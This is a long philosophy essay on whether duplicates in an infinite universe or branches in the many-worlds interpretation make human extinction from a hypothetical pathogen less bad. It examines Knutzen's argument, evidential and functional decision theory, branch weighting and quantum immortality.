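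How much this takes away depends on why the last fifty tigers matter more. Most of the reasons are practical. All future tigers here would descend from those fifty, and without them the forests lose a predator and nobody sees a tiger again. Tigers on an unreachable planet would change none of this, since they could not breed with ours or restock our forests. Learning that they existed would be an odd reason to cut the budget for tiger conservation. The only reason they would remove is the wish for tigers to exist somewhere, because that wish would already be satisfied.

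The same distinction applies to humans. No distant civilisation can resettle Earth after the pathogen, so the future whose loss Parfit thought so bad depends on the people who live here. Surviving duplicates preserve only the additional value of there being humans at all. Even someone who gives that value great weight still has the deaths and the lost future to consider.

One can reply that a rescue on Earth doesn't really save a person who exists in infinitely many places, because that kind of person was going to exist anyway. On this view, a rescue can at most raise the share of such people who survive. But one rescue doesn't change a share of infinitely many people, so the reply would make pulling a single child out of a river equally pointless. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must count individual people as well as kinds. A rescue could have a larger effect if duplicates tend to decide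 as we do, but this depends on disputed views about rational choice.

Valuing a thing for being unique also differs from valuing it as the particular thing it is. A conservative of the kind Mogensen describes cherishes humanity and wants it to continue. If she cherishes the particular community that descends from our ancestors, its duplicates are different communities with different ancestors, so she can be glad that they exist and still mourn the loss of ours.

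### People who will be born elsewhere

Duplicates might affect our reasons concerning future people even if they don't affect our reasons concerning the living. In *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if the universe is large enough for every plausible baby to be born somewhere, declining to create a child here doesn't deprive that child of existence, because such children are still born, mostly in other regions. He concludes that we should care less about creating many people and more about the welfare of those who already exist. On his view, killing people to replace them with happier ones wouldn't benefit the replacements, who exist elsewhere anyway, and would only shorten the average life of the people killed.

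Applied to the pathogen, this reasoning would leave the eight billion deaths just as bad but remove much of the loss of future lives, which is close to an equivalence view. Yudkowsky does not draw this conclusion about extinction, and he admits he isn't sure his reasoning makes sense.

An early commenter on the essay pointed out that if every possible life is lived at least once, and this is all that matters, then nothing we do matters. Every baby is born somewhere, but every living person also survives somewhere, so the argument seems to apply equally to both. Yudkowsky's answer is that he wants as large a proportion as possible of his future selves to be happy, and that each region is responsible for the people already born in it. In an infinite universe, what happens on one planet doesn't change that proportion. Another commenter noted that proportions are easiest to change for rare and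 exotic beings, so someone who cared about proportions would neglect ordinary living people almost entirely.

The appeal to regional responsibility is more promising, because it gives the living a claim as particular people. It also explains why duplicates seem to be better substitutes for future people than for living ones. A duplicate of a living girl is someone else, but before a child is conceived there may be no particular child to lose out, so one birth more easily seems as good as another. Like Roberts's objection to McMahan, however, this argument is about whether merely possible people can lose anything, and it would be just as strong in a small universe. On the total view, a happy life on Earth adds value to the world regardless of who lives elsewhere, unless repeated lives are worth less than original ones.

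### Whether repetition adds value

Schwitzgebel considers that possibility by imagining a universe that begins, runs its course and collapses. He compares three cases, in which this happens once, happens twice in exactly the same way, or repeats forever. There are four simple views about what the repetitions are worth.

- On equal value, repetitions add nothing and take nothing away.
- On linear value, two runs are worth twice as much as one.
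- On diminishing returns, a second run adds something, but less than the first.
- On loss of value, a second run makes the whole worse, perhaps because uniqueness is precious.

Schwitzgebel supports diminishing returns with the story of a goldfish that forgets everything after thirty seconds. It swims round a ring-shaped pool every two minutes and enjoys the same reeds and stones each time as if they were new. If someone explained its situation to the fish, it would still want to swim on, and stopping it would deprive it of something good. He grants that the first lap may be special. He also suspects that the high value we place on rare things, such as the only *Mona Lisa*, may just reflect what people will pay for them.

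Under linear value, the loss of Earth's future counts in full, while under equal value it doesn't count at all as long as the same future happens on another planet. Under diminishing returns, how much it counts depends on how quickly the returns diminish. If each further copy adds half as much value as the one before, one copy among infinitely many is worth nothing. Schwitzgebel assumes that the added value doesn't shrink towards zero, in which case Earth's future is worth at least some fixed amount.

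The goldfish example supports his view only up to a point. The goldfish is a single animal that would go on to enjoy the next lap, whereas duplicates are separate individuals. This difference strengthens the case for the pathogen's victims, since each of them loses experiences that nobody else's can replace for them. It does less for people who will never be born, because they have no lives to interrupt.

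Suffering gives a better reason to reject equal value. Suppose a prisoner is being tortured and exactly the same torture is happening on a distant planet. If repetition adds nothing, stopping the torture here would not make the world better. Yet almost everyone would stop it, and would think that doing so halved the amount of torture. It would be strange if duplicate suffering counted in full but a duplicate happy life didn't count at all.

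A defender could answer that two identical experiences are one experience that happens in two places. Yudkowsky raises the related puzzle of whether a mind running on three computer processors in perfect step is one person or three. If identical experiences count only once, the pathogen's victims don't add to the world's suffering, since infinitely many duplicates die in exactly the same way. But then the death of any one person from an ordinary illness wouldn't add to it either.

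### Whether a duplicate compensates anyone

Suppose there are two Earths, identical until the day the pathogen is released on ours. Sixteen billion people are alive before the release, and eight billion a year later. The survivors on the other Earth gain nothing from our deaths, since they would have lived anyway. Their survival doesn't compensate the victims either, because compensation normally means benefiting the person who suffered the loss, and the victims gain nothing from it. Adding infinitely many Earths doesn't change what happened to any of these people.

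This assumes that your duplicate is someone else. Schwitzgebel takes that view, and he notes that philosophers who discuss personal identity typically deny that a duplicate on another planet is the same person, particularly while the original is still alive. In the ordinary sense of "survive", a man who dies does not survive just because his twin is alive, even if the two are exactly alike.

Some people think that strict identity isn't what matters in survival. They would use a machine that destroyed their body and built an exact copy on Mars as a way of travelling. If only the copy's similarity matters, and not its causal connection to the original, a distant duplicate's recovery from the illness might be as good as one's own. But other duplicates with the same memories don't recover, and some linger in pain for months. A victim who counted all of them as continuations of herself would need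 to know what share of them do well, and would face the measure problem again. This view would also make every other death equally harmless to the person who died, including a murder in a world where humanity goes on.

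## The argument that every possible history occurs anyway

Surviving duplicates don't help the pathogen's victims, but they raise doubt about whether anything that happens on Earth can change the universe as a whole. According to *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009), if every possible variation of our history is real somewhere, the struggle for life "doesn't matter globally". A civilisation would not need to create new universes to keep life going, because life would exist endlessly anyway. Knutzen develops this into a full argument and applies it to human extinction.

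### The premises

Knutzen distinguishes the single history of the whole universe from the many local histories within it. A local history covers a bounded region, such as one the size of our observable universe.

1. Every physically possible finite history occurs somewhere in the universe.
2. Nothing we do affects which of these histories occur.
3. We could change the moral quality of the world as a whole only by affecting which histories occur.
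4. Therefore nothing we do changes the moral quality of the world as a whole.

He uses "moral quality" to mean everything that bears on how good or bad the world is, including any total of welfare.

The physics behind duplicates supports the first premise, which requires only that some histories match ours closely up to a moment of choice and then diverge. In our history, Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand and the First World War followed. In another, Princip's duplicate doesn't shoot and the war never happens. This applies only to options the person could actually choose, since someone's character may rule out certain acts for all their duplicates too.

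Knutzen sees no reason to deny that such near misses exist, because their absence would require something to stop matter elsewhere from ever falling into arrangements close to ours. Without them, the closest alternative to our history might be one in which the Cambrian explosion, the rapid diversification of animals about 540 million years ago, never took place, and nobody would have a duplicate who chose differently.

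Knutzen illustrates the second premise with a woman called Ayumi, who needs help that you can easily give. Suppose you help her. Somewhere else, a duplicate of you doesn't help a duplicate of Ayumi. If you had refused, other duplicates would still have helped. Your choice therefore doesn't change which kinds of history occur or how often they occur. If your duplicates help two times out of three, he says, the laws of physics explain that ratio, and your choice doesn't shift it. You make a local difference, because Ayumi is better off, but no global difference.

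Because of the point about ratios, the argument doesn't need the full first premise. If only 95% of possible histories occurred, one choice still wouldn't change the overall pattern. But the argument does assume that our own history is finite, so it doesn't cover acts with endless effects, like those Schwitzgebel and Barandes describe.

The argument implies that the universe contains human histories of every possible length, whatever happens here. Knutzen writes that, from the standpoint of the whole universe, it is unclear why we should care whether humans in our history die out early in the 22nd century or late in the 567th. He calls our choices "self-locating rather than world-determining" because we seem only to learn from them which kind of history we are in.

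### Why it should matter what happens here

The rules for comparing infinite worlds seem to answer this. Under Tarsney and Wilkinson's rule, for instance, the pathogen counts as a loss even though the total value is infinite. Knutzen is willing to assume that some such rule is correct and that preventing extinction maximises expected value, but he still asks why anyone should care how long humanity lasts in this particular history.

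He directs the question at impersonal consequentialism, the view that we should promote value as judged from what Henry Sidgwick called the "point of view of the universe". From this standpoint, no place matters more because we live there. Someone who surveyed all of reality would find long and short human histories in the same proportions whether or not the pathogen killed everyone on Earth. The rule ranks survival here above extinction here, but it doesn't explain why a person with no attachment to this place should care about the difference.

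Knutzen accepts that our lives are globally insignificant but rejects the nihilist conclusion that what we do doesn't matter. He thinks it far more likely that an argument for nihilism contains a mistake than that our reasons to help people in need are illusory. Most of what makes a life meaningful, such as worthwhile projects and relationships, doesn't depend on changing the universe.

He concludes that ethics in an infinite universe needs a perspective tied to the agent's own location. Since improving the whole is impossible, a duty to make the world better has to mean making it better "around here", which could be as large as the affectable universe. Consequentialists can accept this by aiming at the most value within their own history, much as David Lewis proposed an ethics of our own possible world.

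Knutzen prefers an ethics in which many of our reasons for acting don't depend on producing value. On this view, we should help Ayumi because helping is a fitting response to a person in need. People also have a dignity that makes it wrong to enslave or torture them, and infinitely many cases of torture elsewhere don't make torture more acceptable here.

He finds reasons of this kind for human survival in Johann Frick and Samuel Scheffler. Frick holds that preserving humanity is the fitting response to its value, whether or not this makes the world better. Scheffler distinguishes reasons of love, which concern human survival for its own sake, from reasons of interest, which depend on how our projects, institutions and traditions tie our lives to humanity's future. Both kinds resemble people's concern for their own children, which doesn't weaken if duplicates of those children exist elsewhere.

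These accounts explain why people on Earth should stop the pathogen, but they have limits. A visitor from another planet who could stop it would share Frick's reason but might have none of Scheffler's reasons of interest. Neither account makes clear how much more it matters that humanity lasts a billion years instead of a thousand. An account based on future welfare gives at least a rough answer.

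### Pattern and particulars

The second premise is ambiguous, because "which histories occur" can refer to kinds of history or to particular ones. You can't affect which kinds occur, but you do affect the particular history in this region. Knutzen agrees that Ayumi herself would be worse off if you refused to help. His conclusion about the world as a whole therefore follows only if its moral quality depends solely on the kinds of history it contains and how often each occurs.

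Imagine listing the regions where someone faces your choice, with H for those where Ayumi or her duplicate gets help and N for those where she doesn't:

H, N, H, H, N, H, …

Your region comes first. If you refuse, the first letter changes to N, and no other letter changes to make up for it. The limiting frequency of H stays the same only because a finite number of changes doesn't affect a limit, as with average density.

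This makes "self-locating" a misleading description of the choice. It would be accurate if refusing to help meant changing places with a duplicate who refused, so that he then helped the Ayumi you left behind. But nobody changes places, so your refusal leaves one particular person without help and helps no one else.

The view that only the pattern matters also has an implication that is hard to accept. If the pathogen kills everyone on planets 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on in the endless row of inhabited planets, infinitely many civilisations die. But only seven of them are among the first million planets, and the share that die approaches zero as we count further. Every kind of history is therefore as frequent as before, so on the pattern view these infinitely many extinctions leave the world exactly as good as it was.

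The best argument for the pattern view appeals to impartiality. Suppose two universes contain the same kinds of history in the same proportions but have no inhabitants in common. They seem equally good, since it shouldn't matter which individuals have the good lives and which have the bad ones. If so, the pattern may seem to determine how good any universe is.

But in that case we can compare only the patterns, because nobody exists in both universes. If the same people exist in both, and some of them are worse off in one while nobody is better off, that universe is worse under the Pareto principle, even if the two universes have the same pattern. Impartiality doesn't require us to ignore those people's losses, only to give everyone's losses the same weight. This position has the drawback noted in the discussion of anonymity, that some universes with the same pattern may be incomparable.

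It also lets impersonal consequentialists explain why "here" should matter. A doctor in Lima treats patients in Lima because they are the ones she can treat, and she doesn't have to think that they matter more than patients in Oslo. Someone who prevents an extinction on Earth can likewise give every planet equal weight and act on this one because it is the one they can affect.

Knutzen could reply that we can't state the loss without pointing to this planet. A description of the universe that used no names and no words like "here" would include the same kinds of history with the same frequencies, with or without the pathogen. That is true, whereas in a finite universe the pathogen would add one extinction to the description. This difference counts against impersonal consequentialism only if impartiality requires ignoring everything that such a description leaves out. Defenders of the Pareto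 principle already reject that restriction, because the principle requires us to identify particular people or places across possible outcomes.

### Copies that choose alike

So far we have assumed that the frequencies don't depend on what anyone chooses. Some decision theorists would dispute this, because duplicates who think alike tend to choose alike.

Knobe and colleagues describe a novelist deciding whether to work on his book or watch television. If Nietzsche's doctrine of eternal recurrence were literally true, whatever he chose would happen again infinitely many times, which would make the decision enormously important. In an eternally inflating universe, the option he rejects also happens infinitely many times, so this importance seems to disappear. They acknowledge in a footnote that most of the novelist's duplicates will probably choose as he does, so by working he would maximise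 the expected frequency with which they work. They set this aside by assuming causal decision theory, on which an agent should consider only what an act causes.

Evidential decision theory also counts what an act is evidence for. Suppose that many civilisations face the pathogen in circumstances like ours and that an unknown share of them develop a vaccine. If every share from 0 to 1 initially seems equally likely, the expected share is 1/2. Our own decision is one observation from this group. By Bayes' rule, the expected share rises to 2/3 if we develop the vaccine and falls to 1/3 if we don't.

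The gap of 1/3 shrinks as we learn more about the others. If we had already seen M of these civilisations decide, it would be

1 / (M + 3),

or about one in a million after a million observations. It would be exactly zero only if we already knew the share for certain. That is the situation in the example of Ayumi, where we are simply told that duplicates help two times out of three. Once the ratio is fixed in advance, no choice can be evidence about it.

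Functional decision theory, a more recent alternative to causal decision theory, reaches similar results without relying on evidence. It treats a decision as the output of a procedure that may run in many places at once. Two calculators working out the same sum do not affect each other, but both displays depend on the same arithmetic. On this theory, an agent should ask what would happen if the procedure gave one output or another everywhere it runs. Random events might still lead some duplicates to choose differently, but the frequency of each choice would depend on the procedure.

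This matters because Knutzen explains making a difference in terms of what would have happened if you had acted otherwise. If a different decision here would have meant a different result from the same procedure elsewhere, the global pattern depends on the decision. It can do so even though physical laws explain the pattern, because in regions where people help Ayumi's duplicates, the laws bring this about partly through people deciding to help.

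### Acting as a class

Under the name "class action", Bostrom considers two ways to use such links against infinitarian paralysis. One is rule-consequentialism, which in its simplest form is the view that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. In an infinite population, general acceptance of a rule can have infinite consequences even though each person's acts have finite ones.

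The other treats all your physical copies as one scattered agent, which Bostrom writes as "YOU". If you save a drowning child, that is evidence that your copies do too. If they are spread fairly evenly through space, YOUR acts can raise the density of value in the universe, even though one copy's acts can't. Bostrom adds, following a suggestion that arose in discussions with Yudkowsky, that the group could instead include every instance of a sufficiently similar decision process, whoever carries it out.

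Neither version removes the paralysis by itself, because the total of good and bad in an infinite universe remains undefined even if infinitely many agents act together. Bostrom therefore combines class action with either hyperreal numbers or a rule that ranks worlds by their density of value. Both have the drawback that their results depend on how value is arranged in space and time.

The combination also has the advantage that speculative sources of infinite value, such as descendants who learn to create infinitely many people, no longer dominate every decision. Saving a child would already be linked to infinitely many rescues, and much more strongly than to anything those descendants might do. But this advantage disappears if some infinite values are larger than others, so Bostrom suggests ignoring possibilities that involve the larger ones.

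How we should judge extinction depends on whether the pattern of the whole alone determines its value, and on whether an agent should count its duplicates' decisions. The table shows what changes if we fail to develop the vaccine.

| | Only the pattern matters | Particular people matter |
|---|---|---|
| Count only what the act causes | no difference to the whole | the loss of Earth's people and their future |
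| Count the linked decisions of duplicates | a larger expected share of planets die | expected losses on infinitely many planets |

Knutzen's conclusion follows only in the top left cell. If the links between duplicates exist, rejecting either the pattern view or causal decision theory is enough to avoid it.

### The causal theorist's reply

Causal theorists object that this confuses getting good news with causing good results. A planet beyond the affectable universe will get its vaccine or not, whatever we do. If we fail to develop ours, we may learn something discouraging about that planet, but we haven't harmed anyone there. Suppose a gene makes people both fond of choral singing and prone to heart disease. Leaving the choir might be reassuring evidence about your genes, but it would be foolish to leave for that reason, because it wouldn't protect your heart.

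Evidentialists often answer with cases involving copies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* discusses Douglas Hofstadter's view that you should cooperate with a sufficiently similar player, because this makes it more likely that the other player cooperates too. Hofstadter calls this superrationality. The example is more persuasive than the one about the choir, because the two players are linked by their reasoning about this very choice. A causal theorist can accept that the players are alike and still insist that defecting would have left each of them better off, given what the other did.

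As Bostrom says, causal theorists won't be persuaded by the evidential argument for class action. He adds that they could adopt class action as a moral principle, just as they can accept rule-consequentialism without thinking that one person's obedience causes everyone else's. Those who don't adopt it can still say that the pathogen makes the world worse because it leaves particular people worse off. Only a causal theorist who also accepts the pattern view has to say that the whole is unaffected.

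Even that person may have reason to act on the links if they aren't certain of causal decision theory. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one of which is certainly empty. A highly reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the other if she foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that you would take both. Causal decision theory is indifferent between the options, because the extra box adds nothing, while evidential decision theory strongly favors leaving it. Someone who is 90% confident in causal decision theory therefore has nothing to lose by taking one box. The vaccine decision has the same structure if the pattern is all that matters. Developing the vaccine makes no difference to the whole according to causal decision theory and is better according to evidential decision theory, so even slight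 confidence in the latter favors developing it, as long as doing so sacrifices nothing that matters.

MacAskill and colleagues extend the argument to cases where causal and evidential decision theory disagree. Suppose that the first box always contains one dose of a cure, and that the second contains ten doses only if a predictor who is right 99% of the time foresaw that you would take it alone. Taking both boxes causes you to have one more dose. On the evidential calculation, taking only the second gives an expected 9.9 doses and taking both gives 1.1, a difference of 8.8. For someone with only 1% credence in evidential decision theory, this difference is too small to favor taking only the second box, because 1% of 8.8 is less than 99% of 1. But the evidential gain becomes large enough if just over a thousand other people face the same choice and each is one percentage point more likely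 to take one box if you do.

In an infinite universe, the number of such people has no limit. The evidential stakes grow without bound as we consider larger regions, while the causal stakes stay at one dose, so any credence above zero in evidential decision theory is enough to favor its recommendation. This resembles fanaticism about tiny chances of infinite value, so people who reject fanaticism will have similar doubts here. The infinite version also relies on adding up expected value over growing regions, which can conflict with the Pareto principle for persons. MacAskill and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to people who want to avoid widespread incomparability between infinite worlds.

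There could also be agents who tend to do the opposite of what we do. MacAskill and colleagues think we should expect fewer of these than of agents who choose as we do, unless we have some reason to consider ourselves unusual. If the opposite-choosing agents were more numerous, evidential decision theory could recommend the reverse of what we would normally think best.

### Whose decisions vary with ours

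A link with distant duplicates matters only to someone who cares what happens to other people. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) illustrates this with philosophers who can bet that they live in the larger of two possible universes, where a trillion trillion times as many philosophers face the same bet. If the larger universe is real, a selfish philosopher counts only her own prize, while an altruistic one counts everyone's. Similarly, someone who wants the vaccine only to save their own life gains nothing from the thought that duplicates will develop it too.

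The same work also requires a proposed link between decisions to be self-confirming, meaning that the agents would decide alike if they all believed in it. Selfish and altruistic philosophers fail this test because they want different things. Our decision to protect future generations would therefore be linked mainly with the decisions of others who care about future generations. There would still be infinitely many such agents if duplicates of humanity exist throughout an infinite universe.

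Linked decisions also change how an altruist should think about risk. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that, given plausible assumptions about the world, evidential decision theory requires risk neutrality in moral decisions. Suppose an epidemic threatens a billion people. A cautious government might prefer a treatment that is certain to save 400 million of them to one with a 50% chance of saving them all. But if infinitely many duplicates of the government make the same choice, and chance works independently on each planet, the riskier treatment is virtually certain to succeed on half of those planets, saving an average of 500 million people per planet and leaving little risk to avoid. A technology with a 1% chance of causing extinction would likewise destroy about 1% of the civilisations that adopted it. The evidentialist would count those losses in full,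 but the chance that humanity on Earth might be among them would give no further reason for caution.

Some writers go further and propose cooperating with distant agents whose values differ from ours. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* calls this evidential cooperation in large worlds. If our giving weight to other agents' values is evidence that they give weight to ours, everyone might do better by their own values. When deciding what to do on Earth, we would then have reason to consider what distant civilisations want, including whether they would care about our survival.

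This proposal depends on much more uncertain links between agents' decisions, since those links weaken as the agents become less alike. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that the idea gives humans any practical guidance and suggests that our decisions are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share our values. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) analyses how agents might reach a compromise, but it assumes a finite number of them and leaves open what makes their decisions dependent on each other. The case for preventing extinction depends only on the closer links between civilisations that face the same danger and want to survive it for the same reasons.

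## The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics

Duplicates in distant regions exist only if space is large enough to hold them. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, gives a different reason to think that humanity survives somewhere, one that would apply even in a small universe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), whenever a quantum experiment has several possible outcomes, all of them happen, each in its own world. Worlds also split outside laboratories, for instance when a star explodes. An experiment could in principle distinguish this theory from one in which only one outcome happens, but only with technology far beyond anything we can foresee.

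The worlds, or branches, occupy the same space as ours. Two branches share a past up to the moment they split, and afterwards people in one can't in practice see or influence the other. If a quantum event determines whether the pathogen escapes from a laboratory, the pathogen kills everyone in some branches and never escapes in others.

### Branches and their weights

Quantum mechanics represents the whole universe by a single state, which is a sum with one term for each branch:

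Ψ = α₁ψ₁ + α₂ψ₂ + α₃ψ₃ + …

The number α in front of each term is the branch's amplitude, and the square of its size, |α|², is the branch's weight. The weights add up to one. When a branch splits, its weight divides among its successors, so the total stays the same.

In a theory with a single world, the Born rule says that the squared amplitude of an outcome is the probability that it occurs. In many-worlds theory, every outcome with a nonzero amplitude occurs, and the squared amplitude is the weight of its branch, meaning its share of the quantum state. Nobody can feel this weight, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that things look just as bright to a person in a branch with a tiny weight as to a person in a branch with a large one.

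The quantum state gives each branch a share, or weight, so the loss of humanity in some branches has a definite size. Infinite space has no such shares, which is why physicists still disagree about how to assign them in eternal inflation. Suppose the pathogen kills everyone in branches with a total weight of 1/6, and a better laboratory seal would reduce that to 1/10. Humanity then survives in 9/10 of the weight instead of 5/6, a gain of 1/15. If Earth's future is again worth 48 billion units in each branch where it happens, the seal is worth 48 billion × 1/15, or 3.2 billion units.

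An agent who values outcomes in proportion to weight ranks acts by the sum

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃ + …,

where V is the value of what happens in a branch and w is the branch's weight if the agent performs the act. An agent who believes in a single world, and maximises expected value, ranks them by

p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + p₃V₃ + …,

where p is the probability of each outcome. The Born rule makes each p equal to the corresponding w, so the two sums are the same. Both agents value the seal at 3.2 billion units and would pay the same price for it. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, notes that two such agents would be indistinguishable in their dispositions to act.

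An agent of this kind therefore doesn't need to know whether many-worlds theory is true. Weights that sum to one remove the priority that the theory might otherwise seem to deserve, at any credence, for implying so many more people.

However, most estimates of extinction risk are not branch weights. If experts give a new pathogen a one in six chance of being able to kill everyone, they are probably unsure about its biology, which is the same in nearly all future branches. Humanity therefore survives in either almost all of the branches, by weight, or almost none. The expected loss is still a sixth, because the experts assign a one in six probability to losing nearly everything, but their estimate does not imply that humanity will survive in five-sixths of the branches.

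Branch weights also don't remove the infinities inside a branch. If space is infinite and full of life, the agent still has to compare differences within each branch, as in Tarsney and Wilkinson's rule.

### Why weight should matter

It isn't obvious that anyone should care about branches in proportion to their weight. In a single world, the probability of a disaster measures how likely it is to happen. Under many-worlds, the disaster certainly happens in some branch, and the people there suffer just as much even if the branch has a low weight. David Deutsch argued in 1999 that rational agents must nevertheless use the weights, and Wallace turned his argument into a formal proof.

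In the first, a measurement has two outcomes, "up" and "down", with weights of 1/2 each. One bet pays a prize on "up" and another pays it on "down". After either bet, the agent's successors can erase the record of which outcome occurred and keep only the prize or the lack of one. They don't mind doing so, since they care about the prize and not the record. After the erasure, both bets leave the world in the same physical state. An agent whose preferences agree with those of her successors, and who doesn't distinguish between identical physical states, must therefore be indifferent between the bets, which means she counts the two equally weighted outcomes equally.

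In the second example, the agent wins the prize in a branch of weight 2/3 and gets nothing in a branch of weight 1/3. The winner can make another measurement that splits her branch into two branches of weight 1/3 each, and again she doesn't mind. The prize is now in two of three equally weighted branches, so the original winning branch must count twice as much as the losing one. Wallace extends this reasoning to other weights and to rewards of different sizes.

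An alternative is to count branches and treat them all equally. Wallace replies that there is no definite number of branches, because splitting is continuous and the boundaries between branches depend partly on how finely we describe the world. Even in an idealised case with exact numbers, counting gives odd results. Suppose humanity survives in one branch and dies in another. If the survivors then carry out ten successive two-way measurements, their branch becomes 1,024 branches, and humanity survives in 1,024 out of 1,025. The counting rule would make the extinction almost negligible just because the survivors took measurements.

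Critics mostly attack the assumptions of the proof. *Everett's Missing Postulate and the Born Rule* (2019) accepts that the Born rule follows from Wallace's axioms but finds them neither self-evident nor sufficiently motivated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes recent papers on the programme as mostly critical. *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) adds that the original proofs covered only agents who were already sure of many-worlds theory and knew the quantum state.

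In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2003), a sympathetic critic, defends weighting without relying on the proof. She denies that people about to split should feel uncertain about what will happen to them, since they know that they will have one successor who sees "up" and another who sees "down". They should care about both as their own future, and the weights measure how much they care about each.

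But this makes it harder to defend Deutsch's assumption that it makes no difference how someone carries out a given measurement. Different devices might produce different patterns of branches, and someone who cares about all the branches could have reason to prefer one device to another. Greaves therefore thinks that believers in many worlds should accept weighting by squared amplitude as a basic principle of rationality. On her view, the proof shows that the principle is coherent but wouldn't persuade anyone who rejected it.

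This is a weaker foundation than Deutsch hoped for, but single-world theories have no stronger one. As Wallace points out, standard decision theory doesn't prove that people should bet in line with known objective probabilities. Most philosophers assume it. If an objection to weighting applied equally to ordinary probability, it would leave us without guidance about extinction risk in any universe.

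These arguments start from a person's concern for her own successors, but they seem to extend naturally to extinction, which affects everyone. If each person weighs her own possible futures by squared amplitude, someone who cares impartially about all these people has no evident reason to use other weights.

Huw Price proposes a more demanding rule, under which an agent treats her successors as a just ruler treats subjects and doesn't let some suffer badly to benefit the rest. Wallace answers that she can respect much of this concern by assigning very bad outcomes a very large negative value, but his axioms rule out an absolute refusal to accept a terrible outcome, however small its weight. A rule that strict would be useless for decisions about extinction, since almost everything we could do, including vaccine research, leads to catastrophe in branches of some tiny weight. Price's concern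 would still make extinction in a few branches matter more than its weight suggests.

### Caring only that some branch survives

To be indifferent to the pathogen, an agent would have to care only whether humanity survives in at least one branch. The table compares this with valuing survival in proportion to branch weight.

| Weight of the branches where humanity survives | Value in proportion to weight | Value if one surviving branch is enough |
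|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

On this valuation the laboratory seal is worthless, because humanity survives in some branch with or without it. The same reasoning permits any gamble that leaves a surviving branch. Suppose a new power station would make electricity slightly cheaper but would destroy the Earth each day in all but a millionth of the remaining branch weight. After ten days, humanity would survive in only 10^-60 of the original weight, yet on this valuation nothing would have been lost. Anyone who accepted the valuation and had any preference for cheaper electricity should switch the station on.

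Few people would accept the corresponding attitude in ordinary life. A father who cared only that his daughter got home safely in some branch would have no reason to stop her running into traffic. The pathogen also kills eight billion individuals, so it doesn't help to reply that a child matters as an individual whereas what matters about humanity is that the species continues.

The valuation also puts people in conflict with their own successors. Suppose the world is about to split into a safe branch and a dangerous one, and someone in the dangerous branch could still save humanity there by making a sacrifice. Before the split, an agent with this valuation doesn't care whether her successor makes the sacrifice, because humanity's survival in the safe branch is enough. But her successor will want to make it if she cares about humanity's survival in the branches still ahead of her. Wallace's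 requirement of consistency over time rules out this kind of conflict.

The agent could avoid the conflict by having her successor count the safe branch too, though her successor can no longer affect it. But then she should also count all the branches that split from hers in the past. Humanity almost certainly survives in some of those already, so she had no reason to care about its survival here even before the danger arose.

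Like surviving duplicates, the other branches can preserve at most whatever extra value there may be in humanity existing at all. They do not make the deaths and lost futures any less bad in the branches where the pathogen escapes.

Other philosophers have discussed preferences for a spread of outcomes. In an example from Adam Elga, which Tim Maudlin later used against Wallace's axioms, a student who likes both physics and history uses a quantum coin so that one successor studies each subject. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* questions whether this would satisfy her, because each successor still misses a subject. With extinction, the disappointment is far more one-sided, because only the people in one branch get a future.

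### Expecting to find oneself alive

Some people reach a similar indifference by thinking about what they will experience. The physicist Euan Squires described a game of Russian roulette in which a quantum measurement decides whether the player dies instantly. He noted that the player should always expect to survive, because one successor survives and nobody experiences the other outcome. Tegmark has defended this idea, known as quantum immortality, while Wallace, the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosopher David Papineau reject it.

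*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* gives the most careful defence. It distinguishes the question of what will happen, which is answered using squared amplitudes, from the question of where one will find oneself. The second question is conditional, like asking what sort of home a child would have if one had a child. Only branches with living successors bear on what one's successors will experience, just as only possibilities in which the child exists bear on what home the child would have. The Deutsch–Wallace proof can't rule out valuing one's future this way, because it assumes from the start which outcomes have value.

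That last point is correct, since a theory of rational choice can't by itself show that death is bad. But although the conditional question leaves the other branches out of the answer, they are just as real, and the deaths in them are just as bad. Carroll argues that if you lose a dollar in one branch, it is no consolation that someone in another branch won a million, because after the split you are different people. Similarly, the survivor's good fortune is no consolation to those who die in other branches.

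Choosing by the conditional answer is also alarming because, like the average view, it can favor eliminating good lives when others are better. Suppose humanity faces three good futures of equal weight, with values of 2, 6 and 10. The average over surviving branches is 6. A device that destroyed everyone in the first two branches would raise this average to 10, but it would lower the weighted total from 6 to about 3.3, and the people in those branches would have good reason to sabotage it.

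The defence applies only to the value people get from their own experiences. It explicitly leaves out other things they care about, such as the grief of those left behind. A person who expects to experience only survival can therefore still want other people to live and future generations to exist, and these are most of what is at stake in extinction.

Your own survival also doesn't guarantee humanity's. Suppose a vaccine saves everyone in branches with half of the total weight, you alone are immune in branches with a quarter, and nobody survives in the rest. You are then the last human in a third of the branches, by weight, where you survive. The argument also works best for an instant, unexpected death, but the pathogen takes a year, and its victims would experience the branches in which they fell ill.

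*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* tries to answer some of these difficulties with a story about fusion reactors. Humanity has relied on the reactors for more than twenty years when physicists discover that they should trigger vacuum decay within about five minutes. Vacuum decay is a change in the state of empty space that spreads at the speed of light and would kill everyone without warning. Nobody finds a better theory, so scientists conclude that the reactors have been destroying the world in almost every branch. Closing them suddenly would cause famine and war. The survivors gradually stop worrying, and the paper takes this as evidence that quantum immortality fits what people actually value.

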